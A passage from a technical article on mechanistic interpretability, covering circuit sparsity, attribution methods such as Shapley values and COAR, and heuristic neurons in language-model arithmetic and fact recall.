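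About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave almost perfect faithfulness. The circuits also passed the opposite test: when the researchers ablated only these neurons, the margin fell almost as far as when they ablated all of them. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is roughly 0.04% of them. (Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, which makes the true share even smaller.)

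The circuits look less compact when measured by connections. Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons, removed connections between them, and found that they needed about 100,000 connections to keep faithfulness above 80%. The test also leaves the attention heads running, so the 200 neurons do not reproduce the output on their own.

A single neuron sometimes has a large effect. Arora and colleagues gave the model 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons passed their threshold for importance. Scaling the activation of one of them, a neuron associated with state capitals, made the model name the state instead of its capital for most of the 50 questions. The neuron therefore strongly influences that step, though the other neurons may still matter for the answer. Arora and colleagues say that reasonably complete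 circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found even smaller circuits in models that grade text. They tested five models on five tasks, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical and rating reviews from one to five stars. Each test used two prompts of equal length that should receive different ratings. They ran the model on one prompt, set selected edges to the values they had on the other, and measured how far this moved the expected rating, which is the average of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities. If the expected ratings for the two prompts are 2.2 and 4.2, and changing some edges raises the lower one to 4.0, those edges recover 0.9 of the gap.

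In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the gap. One of these was Gemma-3-12B judging grammaticality, where the edges were chosen from about 1.46 million. Random edges recovered almost nothing. The method failed for Gemma-3-12B on two tasks, choosing between chatbot answers and rating Yelp reviews, where recovery stayed near zero. For Llama-3.1-8B, the other exception, recovery rose slowly on a test of whether one sentence follows from another and peaked at about 0.40 on Yelp reviews.

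These numbers are small partly because the method treats each edge separately at each token position. In an experiment on GPT-2 small in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), circuits defined this way had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones but were just as faithful. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every position even if it matters at only one.

Feldhus and colleagues restored edges using values from a complete run on the other prompt, so an edge near the output can carry a judgement that the whole network helped to compute. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-27B choosing between chatbot answers, five edges recovered the entire gap, which the researchers attribute to a few edges in deep layers. The experiment shows that those five edges can pass the judgement to the output, but not that they can compute it on their own. Arora and colleagues' test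 is stricter because the neurons they keep have to compute their own activations while the other neurons are fixed at their average values.

Feldhus and colleagues also tested whether the same activity would produce a verdict in another format. For the components shared by the rating task and a version with verbal labels such as "yes" and "no", they saved the activity from a prompt with a top rating and inserted it into a prompt that should get a negative label. On the sentence-inference task, this flipped the label in 99% of pairs in Qwen2.5-7B but in fewer than 5% in each of the other four models. The researchers think the inserted signal was too weak once divided among that task's three competing labels. Activity that is enough to change one output may therefore not be enough to change another, even when both express the same judgement.

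### Attention design

A network's design may also affect how concentrated a circuit is. In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own queries, keys and values. The queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and the head uses those weights to average the values, which are vectors. In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use to save memory, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head.

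*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, which use standard multi-head attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. It removed heads one at a time, most damaging first, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. Because this tests necessity, the numbers below don't show how large a circuit would be sufficient for the task.

| Model | Attention | Names task | Copying from a repeated sequence | Recalling facts |
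|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped | 1 | 6 | 1 |

KV heads and query heads are not equivalent units. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 KV heads per layer, so removing one KV head affects seven query heads. Qwen2.5-1.5B has two KV heads per layer, so removing one disables half of a layer's attention. Some of the concentration therefore comes from counting KV heads instead of query heads.

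Some of the critical heads may be ones that every task needs, rather than the place where the model chooses a name or a fact. In both Qwen models in the table, the most important head for names and for facts was in the first attention layer. Venkatesh found that removing random heads from middle layers did no harm, but that does not rule out the possibility that every task needs these first-layer heads.

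The fact-recall results depend heavily on the choice of facts. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only 4 on the larger, harder set of facts that it knew. The two families also answered different facts in different prompt formats. Venkatesh acknowledges that they also differ in training data and methods, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models trained with each design. Kervadec and colleagues' ten models include both designs (OLMo 2 at these sizes uses standard attention and Llama 3.1 uses grouped queries), and their error curves had much the same shape. So if attention design makes a large difference, it does not show up clearly in measurements of the full output distribution.

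### Why margins give smaller circuits

A margin compares only two tokens. In the three-token example, the full model gave "are" 0.60, "were" 0.30 and "is" 0.10. A different subnetwork might give them 0.84, 0.02 and 0.14. "Are" is still six times as probable as "is", so the margin is the same and the subnetwork has perfect faithfulness by that measure. Its total variation distance is 0.28, because the probability of "were" has fallen from 0.30 to 0.02. A circuit for the margin can leave out every component that helps to choose between present and past tense, or between a verb and an adverb, while a circuit for the full distribution needs all of these components.

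The baseline also matters. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) describes the usual procedure for contrasting sentences such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". Edges outside the circuit keep their values from the plural sentence, while edges inside it respond to the singular one. The faithfulness formula is the same as before, but the baseline is the intact model's score on the plural sentence instead of the score with every component ablated. Even with no edges in the circuit, the network produces a fluent continuation of the plural sentence, so the circuit only has to change the verb from plural to singular. In Kervadec and colleagues' test, the omitted edges supply nothing, so the subnetwork also has to rebuild everything the two sentences have in common.

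Bayat Makou and colleagues combined features of both tests in their search for copying circuits. They gave the omitted edges activity from a similar sequence, as in a contrast, but tried to preserve the full output distribution, using KL divergence to measure the change. The circuits they used to set their thresholds contained 2.6% to 32.9% of the edges, or about 440 to 3,500 edges. These counts are only roughly comparable with the 200 edges in the judge study, because the models, tasks and definitions of an edge all differ.

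Margins also keep circuits small because a circuit can match the full model's margin while leaving out the components that oppose it. In case C from the discussion of counting, any 300 of the 650 positive components reproduce the margin of 3.0 exactly on their own. A search can even find a circuit whose margin is larger than the full model's. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) discusses this problem and reports that its search performed worse with logit differences than with KL divergence, which is never negative.

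The May study gives the clearest evidence that the size of the subnetwork needed depends on the measure, because it scored the same subnetworks in more than one way. About 0.1% of the edges recovered the top token and 1% recovered about half of the probability, but recovering the rest took much more of the graph. Claims that computation is sparse and claims that it is dense can therefore both be right about the same model. For example, a model's choice between "is" and "are" may depend on a few hundred neurons even if its full distribution over the next word depends on a large part of the network.

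How well a small circuit reproduces an output also depends on which connections the experimenter keeps. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, rather than only the connections their search had selected, accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher. A short list of components can therefore look sufficient because the test includes many connections that the search had rejected.

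A circuit that works for one kind of sentence may not cover the whole task. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template, with a lot of overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find one circuit for the whole task, even if each template has a small one, because people can phrase a sentence in countless ways.

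## Dividing an output among its components

Attribution gives every component an attribution score for how much it contributed to an output, whereas a circuit study sorts components into those it keeps and those it removes. A diffuse decision should produce many small scores that together account for the output. Small scores can have other causes, though, and a component's score can vary greatly between methods.

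### Reading contributions from the residual stream

The simplest method, direct logit attribution, relies on the residual stream being a sum. Let vᵢ be the vector that component i adds to the stream, and let d be the model's stored vector for the chosen token minus its stored vector for the rival. If the model compared the raw stream with its stored vectors, component i would add vᵢ · d (the sum of the entry-by-entry products) to the margin.

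But most transformers normalize the stream first. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, σ. It also applies some learned constants, which one can fold into d and a constant term. Because σ depends on all the components at once, the margin is no longer a sum of separate terms. Researchers get around this by holding σ at the value it had on the input in question:

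direct contribution of component i = (vᵢ · d) / σ

These scores add up exactly to the margin, as long as the input token and the constant terms get scores too.

Suppose three components contribute 6, 2 and 4 before normalization, and σ is 4. Their scores are 1.5, 0.5 and 1.0, and the margin is 3.0. If subtracting the first component from the final stream lowers σ to 3, the margin becomes 6 ÷ 3 = 2.0. That is a drop of 1.0, although the component's score was 1.5.

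Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this discrepancy for the attention heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 passages. They compared each head's score with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output and recalculated σ. The average gap was 49% of the average size of the true change. They used raw logits, and the gap is probably smaller for margins, which rescaling affects less. After they replaced every LayerNorm with a fixed rescaling and briefly retrained the model, the two measures agreed exactly, and the model predicted text almost as well as before.

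A component's direct contribution to the output, even when computed exactly, leaves out the component's effects through later layers. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) therefore uses direct contributions to rank attention heads, but does not assume that their sum equals the effect of intervening on those heads.

### Leave-one-out, integrated gradients and Shapley values

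To include indirect effects, let f(S) be the output when the experimenter ablates every component outside the set S. N is the set of all n components, and ∅ is the empty set.

The leave-one-out score is the effect of an ordinary single ablation:

LOOᵢ = f(N) − f(N without i)

Unlike integrated gradients and Shapley values, these scores need not add up to f(N) − f(∅), the difference in output between the intact network and one with every component ablated.

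Integrated gradients gives each component a dial, αᵢ, that runs from 0 (ablated) to 1 (normal). It turns all the dials up together and adds up the part of the change that comes from dial i:

IGᵢ = ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂αᵢ (t, t, …, t) dt

The derivative inside the integral, called the gradient, is how fast the output changes as dial i turns. The gradient at full strength alone can be misleading. If the output climbs steadily from 0 to 2.0 by the time a component's dial is halfway up and then stays level, the gradient at full strength is 0. But the gradient is 4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so its average is 2.0, the component's full effect. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 for input features such as pixels, where the path runs from a baseline, often a black image, to the actual image.

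The Shapley value comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in the early 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a group among its members:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum is over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of components in S. The result is the average change in the output when i is switched on, taken over all possible orders of switching on the components one at a time. Within any one order, the components' changes add up to f(N) − f(∅), so their averages do too. Calculating the value exactly takes 2ⁿ runs, so researchers usually estimate it from a sample.

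Scores that sum to the output can still hide how the components work together. Take components P and Q again. Removing both lowers the margin by 2.0, and suppose this leaves a margin of 0.

| Relationship between P and Q | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one another | 0 | 1.0 |
| Equal and independent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Each useless without the other | 2.0 | 1.0 |

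The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, because P and Q play identical roles and their scores must total 2.0. For the same reason, a hundred interchangeable copies of one mechanism would each get a hundredth of the credit. A long list of small Shapley values therefore does not establish that a decision is diffuse in the strict sense.

### Eleven voters

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern introduce a measure they call the degree of responsibility, using the example of a candidate who wins a vote 11 to 0 when six votes would have been enough. They remark that people would ordinarily describe the cause of the victory as somewhat "diffuse".

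If any one voter had switched sides, the same side would still have won, 10 to 1, so every voter has a leave-one-out score of 0. If all eleven votes instead start on the losing side and move to the winning side one at a time in random order, the sixth move changes the outcome. Each voter is equally likely to be sixth, so each has a Shapley value of 1/11.

A voter's degree of responsibility for a result is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make the result depend on that voter. If five other people switched in an 11 to 0 vote, the vote would be 6 to 5 and each remaining supporter would be decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

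In an actual 6 to 5 vote, any member of the majority could have changed the result alone.

| Score | Each voter, 11 to 0 | Each majority voter, 6 to 5 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | Whether the result would change if this person alone switched |
| Shapley value | 1/11 | 1/6 | This person's share of the result, averaged over all orders |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 1 | How close this person was to being decisive |

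Degrees of responsibility are not shares of anything. They total 11/6 in the landslide and 6 in the close vote.

These numbers all concern who won. If we score the winner's lead instead, each switched vote changes it by exactly two, whatever the other voters do, so the leave-one-out score and the Shapley value are both 2 for every voter. The votes therefore contribute additively to the lead, but far from additively to who wins. Likewise, a researcher who measures a model's logit margin is more likely to find additive contributions than one who counts correct answers.

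*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives a version in which one person controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. The first has a degree of responsibility of 1. The second has 1/2, because those three votes would be decisive if the first person split the eight votes 4–4. If the eight votes could not be split, the second person would get 0, as with the other two scores. The choice of permitted changes matters here much as the choice of ablation method does in a network.

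Chockler and Halpern's definition can also distinguish a working part from its backup. In one of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Both children have a leave-one-out score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/2. But Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0, provided the causal model records whose rock hit the bottle. A name mover head and its backup are in a similar position, so a researcher applying the definition would need to know which head supplied the name in the intact network, as well as what happens after each removal. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

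### Predicting what happens when many parts go

Scores can also be judged by how well they predict experimental results. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) introduces a method based on this idea, called COAR (component attribution via regression).

They mostly studied image classifiers whose components are convolutional filters, small pattern detectors that the network slides across an image. For one image, COAR sets a random 5% or 10% of the filters to zero and records the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one. After tens of thousands of repetitions, it fits a linear model:

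predicted margin = b + the sum of wᵢ over the components that remain

The fitted number wᵢ is the score of component i. To test the scores, Shah and colleagues removed new random sets of components and compared the predicted margins with the measured ones.

| Network and data | Components | Share removed | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 |
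| ResNet-50, ImageNet images | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.66 |

On ImageNet, the best alternative, leave-one-out scores, reached a correlation of only 0.34. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a linear prediction can account for, about 42% for COAR and 12% for leave-one-out. The two probably differ because a leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one filter while all its backups are in place. Each COAR run on ImageNet removes 1,136 filters at once, so a filter's score also reflects what it does when some of its backups are gone.

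COAR leaves more than half of the variation on ImageNet unexplained. Some of this is estimation error, since the researchers fitted 22,720 scores to 100,000 runs. But on CIFAR-10, using a fifth as many runs lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65. More runs would probably not help much there, so most of the shortfall probably comes from component effects that are not additive.

The scores also depend on how much of the network is missing. For GPT-2, the correlation was 0.89 when Shah and colleagues removed 1% of the components and 0.83 when they removed 5%. On ImageNet, scores fitted to 5% removals were better at predicting small removals, and scores fitted to 10% removals were better at predicting large ones. It would therefore be a mistake to read wᵢ as a fixed amount that component i contributes under all conditions. (Even a very good linear fit need not mean that the underlying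 mechanism is additive, a problem familiar from genetics.)

### How three filters can change a prediction

Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit models. To correct an error, they zeroed the components whose scores were much lower on the misclassified image than on a set of ordinary images. The ImageNet model had labelled a picture of a ballpoint pen as a keyboard. Zeroing 3 of its 22,720 filters corrected the label and left the average margin on other images unchanged. They could correct every error in the validation set this way, one at a time, and the median drop in overall accuracy was at most 0.2%.

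Other edits targeted whole groups of images:

- Removing 8 filters lowered the ImageNet model's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20%, with no visible effect on other classes.
- Removing 26 filters from a model that classifies hair colour raised accuracy on its worst group from 47% to 85%, at the cost of 5% of its overall test accuracy.
- Removing 25 filters, about 1% of the total, largely disabled a planted trigger. The researchers had trained a CIFAR-10 model with a blue square on half of its airplane pictures, so adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. After the edit, accuracy on images with the square was 84%.

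Removing a few components can change an output that many components produced, so the pen example does not show that three filters made the decision. Suppose 500 components each add 0.1 to the margin of the correct label and 502 each subtract 0.1. The margin is −0.2, so the model gets the image wrong. Removing any three of the 502 opposing components raises the margin to +0.1 and corrects the answer. The effective number of contributors is 1,002, and the three removed components supplied only 0.3% of the total activity for and against the label.

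An experimenter can flip an output by removing contributions that add up to slightly more than the margin. The margin can be tiny compared with the contributions on either side, and the experimenter can pick the most useful components from thousands. The number of removals needed is therefore a poor measure of how many components took part. It depends on how close the decision was, just as one voter can reverse a 6 to 5 vote but not an 11 to 0 vote.

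The trigger is better evidence of localization. Shah and colleagues chose a list of 25 filters using only ten pairs of images, and that fixed list recovered 47 of the 52 lost percentage points across the test images. Those images were probably not all close calls. The trigger's effect on the output apparently depends on a small group of filters, even if each ordinary classification depends on many more.

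Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact did not help to edit it. These edits seem to conflict with that finding, and Shah and colleagues see their results as support for the opposite view, but the two studies tested different things. COAR's edits set components to zero, which is the same change whose effect COAR predicts. Causal tracing measures the effect of restoring activity, whereas the edits that Hase and colleagues tried rewrote weights.

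### When scores that add up mislead

Researchers use the same kinds of score for a model's inputs and its training examples as for its components, and *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets out a common framework for all three. The best-known theoretical objection comes from work on inputs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that satisfy two conditions:

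- A method is *complete* if the scores sum to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
- A method is *linear* if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each input, the score of an input depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, satisfy both. Now suppose a user wants to know how the output responds to small changes in one input, and has two possible answers in mind, such as "it rises" and "it falls". Specificity is the chance of recognizing the first kind of behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of recognizing the second, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any test based on complete and linear scores satisfies

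specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss does equally well, with 0.5 for each. The theorem requires a class of models flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent.

Suppose a model has one input, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the actual input of 1. A complete method must give the input a score of 1. The output might rise steadily between the two inputs and keep rising, or it might climb to 1.5 halfway along and be falling when it reaches 1 at the actual input. A small increase in the input would raise the output in the first case and lower it in the second, but the score is the same.

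This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested them on networks trained on eight tabular and image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing an input would raise the output and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients sometimes did better on the simpler tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

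The theorem concerns small changes to continuous inputs, so it does not apply directly to switching components off. But the table for P and Q shows a similar problem. When P and Q each have a Shapley value of 1.0, removing P alone could lower the margin by 0, 1.0 or 2.0.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question first and then answering it by running the model many times. COAR largely follows this advice, since it predicts the margin after components are removed at random and anyone can check the predictions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) also compares its scores with ablation results. Within a layer, its ranking of components by influence on later MLP blocks had an average rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.96 with the damage from ablating them, depending on the model. For influence on later attention heads, the average correlation was 0.72 to 0.86.

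In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) train the scores on the task itself. They repeatedly pick a random circuit size, keep roughly that many of the top-scoring components, and replace the activity of the others with their activity on a contrasting prompt. They then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. They argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply, because only the order of the scores matters and the scores need not add up to a particular total. They also point out that Bilodeau and colleagues had called for a method that optimizes the task directly.

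Their method leads a public benchmark for finding circuits, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. However, the benchmark averages faithfulness over circuit sizes, so circuits that matched the full model's margin at every size would score about 1. To score 5.6, the circuits must produce much larger margins than the full model, presumably because they leave out opposing components. The paper acknowledges that the measure has no upper limit and adds a second one, based on how often a circuit still favors the right answer. Stating the task makes scores testable, but the choice of task limits how informative they are.

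### Scoring groups of components

Single-component scores are not enough when effects do not add. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that the effect of patching a set of components equals the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more. For P and Q, the interaction term is 2.0 if they are copies, 0 if they are independent and −2.0 if each is useless without the other. Ten components have 1,013 such terms.

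The terms can be large. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 144 attention heads lowered the margin on the names task by 3.68, less than ablating only the 26 heads in the circuit did. Once the circuit was ablated, ablating the other 118 heads raised the margin.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also worked out that a component interacts little with the rest of the network if the two prompts produce similar activity or if the later layers respond almost linearly. They ranked the heads of GPT-2 small twice, once by patching corrupted activity into a normal run and once by doing the reverse. For subject–verb agreement, where the two prompts differ in a single word ("The parent" and "The parents"), the rank correlation was 0.996. For the names task with unrelated names in the second prompt, it was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Single-component scores are therefore most trustworthy when the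 two prompts differ as little as they do in the agreement task.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses interactions to find backup heads. It scores each head in the intact model and again after removing the main heads, then compares the two scores. On its benchmark, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that scored only the intact model.

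Testing every group is impossible in a large network, so *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few parts. The method works on inputs. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words treat "never" and "fails" as separately positive, while SPEX scores the pair.

It does this by rewriting f as a sum with one coefficient for each possible group T:

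f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

Here |S∩T| is the number of active members of T, so switching any one member of T on or off changes the term's sign. Of the 2ⁿ coefficients, SPEX looks for the few large ones. It chooses which parts to mask using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages sent over noisy channels. This lets it handle about 1,000 inputs, whereas earlier methods for scoring interactions reached about 20.

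The individual coefficients for P and Q are both −0.5 in all three cases. Only the coefficient for the pair differs: −0.5 for copies, 0 for independent parts and +0.5 for parts that need each other. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for converting these coefficients into Shapley values that uses only the coefficients for groups with an odd number of members. Pair coefficients therefore don't affect the Shapley values, which is why the values for P and Q were identical in all three cases.

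ProxySPEX uses about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It relies on the observation that when a large group has a strong interaction, smaller groups within it usually do too. Butler and colleagues fit a set of decision trees to the model's outputs and read the coefficients from the trees. They applied the method to attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, taking three layers at a time and measuring accuracy on multiple-choice history questions. When they used these coefficients to choose which heads to remove, the pruned Llama answered more questions correctly than it did when they chose heads with a linear model. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in late layers than in early ones.

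Some of that interaction may come from measuring accuracy instead of margins, which is like recording only who won the election. Averaging over many questions reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

These methods have had few independent checks. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) notes that researchers have tested SPEX on only a handful of datasets. It also questions the comparison with human annotations, because the annotators marked a flat set of words while SPEX produces logical combinations.

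In *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026) argue that COAR and similar methods miss joint effects because they assume that the effects of separate parts add up. They replace the linear model with a small neural network, then calculate how the effect of changing one part varies with changes in one or two others. So far they have scored the particles that a physics classifier takes as input, at most 32 at a time, rather than the classifier's components.

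SPEX and ProxySPEX assume that only a few interactions matter, which is their main limitation for diffuse decisions. If an output depended on thousands of weak interactions, they would miss most of them, although their poor predictions on new combinations would reveal that something was missing. ProxySPEX also does badly when a large group interacts but its subgroups do not, as with parity. The ResNet-50 that Shah and colleagues studied has about 258 million pairs of filters, far more than the 100,000 runs they used to score the filters individually.

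## Tasks solved by many weak rules

Researchers have to study one behaviour at a time to find out what a component responds to, because attribution scores do not show this. In arithmetic and factual recall, they have found many components that each follow a simple rule, but no single rule is enough to pick out the right answer.

### Arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out intermediate steps. They mostly analyzed Llama 3 8B, which has a single token for every whole number below 1,000 and so has to produce 158 in one step.

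A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position. From layer 16 of 32 onwards, a simple classifier could read the answer from the residual stream at that position, and the MLP blocks in these layers contributed most to producing it. The researchers patched the neurons in those blocks one at a time and ranked them by their effect. For each of the four operators, faithfulness was high when they kept only the top 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%, or 3,200 over 16 layers) and set the rest to their averages. This faithfulness measure is lenient because it divides the right answer's logit by the highest logit, so a right answer with a logit of 19 scores 0.95 even if a wrong answer has 20.

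The researchers then plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 was most active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and the vector it adds to the stream raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the result is a multiple of 8, when a certain digit appears in a certain place, or when the two numbers are equal. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

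This made-up example shows how such rules could combine to give 158. Each rule adds 0.5 to the logit of every number that fits it.

| Rule (illustrative logits) | 158 | 156 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Result is even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Last digit is 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

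All four rules support 158, and none singles it out. But its margin over 156 comes entirely from the last-digit rule, and its margin over 258 entirely from the range rule. So an answer's total score can come from many rules even when its margin over one rival comes from a single rule. In the real model, many neurons with overlapping rules contribute different amounts.

Ablation supports this explanation. When the researchers removed all the neurons that follow one rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it generally fell further on prompts that fit the rule than on others. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer whose rules fitted the prompt brought accuracy close to zero. The prompts that Llama got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. However, the matching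 neurons on the prompts it got wrong added slightly less to the right answer's score.

The labels themselves are less reliable. An automatic procedure gave at least one label to 91% of the 3,200 neurons. For a rule that covers k prompts, it took the k prompts that most activated the neuron and accepted the rule if more than 60% of them fitted it. "The result is even" covers about half of all prompts, so a neuron unrelated to that rule would score about 50% by chance. The procedure also had hundreds of candidate rules, which made chance matches more likely.

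The rules may also not be independent. A neuron that responds when two numbers differ by 150 to 180 needs an estimate of that difference from earlier in the model. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that respond to just one of the two numbers and seem to prepare information for later layers. The rules' contributions add up at the output, but the model has to combine the two numbers before that.

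### Later studies of addition

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for arithmetic written as symbols, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. The copied activations may already contain the answer, so the test doesn't show what went wrong in the failed run.

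The rule labels were less stable than the neurons. On average, 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama 3 8B got exactly the same kinds of label in all three formats, though their labels overlapped considerably.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give a more compact description. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activity from the month question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually answered 14, or sometimes 114.

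Much of this addition depends on 28 neurons in layer 18. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in that MLP block cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups that respond to the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The cycle of 10 works like a clock face with ten marks. Each neuron in the group adds an arrow whose length is set by its activation, and the combined arrow points to the last digit of the sum. For 18 + 4, it points to 2. The other cycles narrow down which number ending in 2 is correct.

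A catalogue of rules lists "the result ends in 2" and "the result ends in 3" separately, although they are two positions of one variable on the clock face. Nikankin and colleagues' list is therefore long partly because it describes the model neuron by neuron. But several cycles remain, and the phrase "addition mechanism" can obscure them. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) points out that a single label for this circuit suggests one self-contained mechanism, when researchers find several interacting ones. The cycles may also be only part of the explanation, since Feucht and colleagues had to amplify them tenfold to steer the model's answers reliably.

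Both descriptions could be right about different stages of the computation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) proposes that models represent numbers as points on a helix, which records both a number's size and its position in repeating cycles. In GPT-J, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 read from it and raise the scores of number tokens. Nikankin and colleagues also studied GPT-J, and most of the layers they searched for heuristic neurons are in this second stage. Many of those neurons may therefore be converting a sum the model has already computed into token scores.

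In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced features instead of neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, and found parallel rules. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that it ends in 5. Together these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

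Nikankin and colleagues warned that their conclusions might not hold for models that split numbers into single digits. A small exploratory analysis in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) suggests that heuristic neurons may be rough versions of routines that each handle one digit position.

In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, writing the answer one digit at a time. Activity in the last layer clustered by the digit the model was about to write, and within each cluster by the carry. The model seems to get the carry by rounding down a continuous estimate. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so together they contribute 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 to the hundreds column, and the correct carry is 1. If the true value is 1.98, a small error can push the estimate past 2 and make the digit wrong by one. Many parts of the network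 may contribute to this estimate, but the error in the estimate is enough to explain the wrong digit.

### Recalling a fact

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8B completes prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". They looked at the last position, where the model predicts the answer, whereas the experiments on alternative layer paths concerned how a model processes the subject's name. They used direct logit attribution and split each head's contribution by the words the head was reading from.

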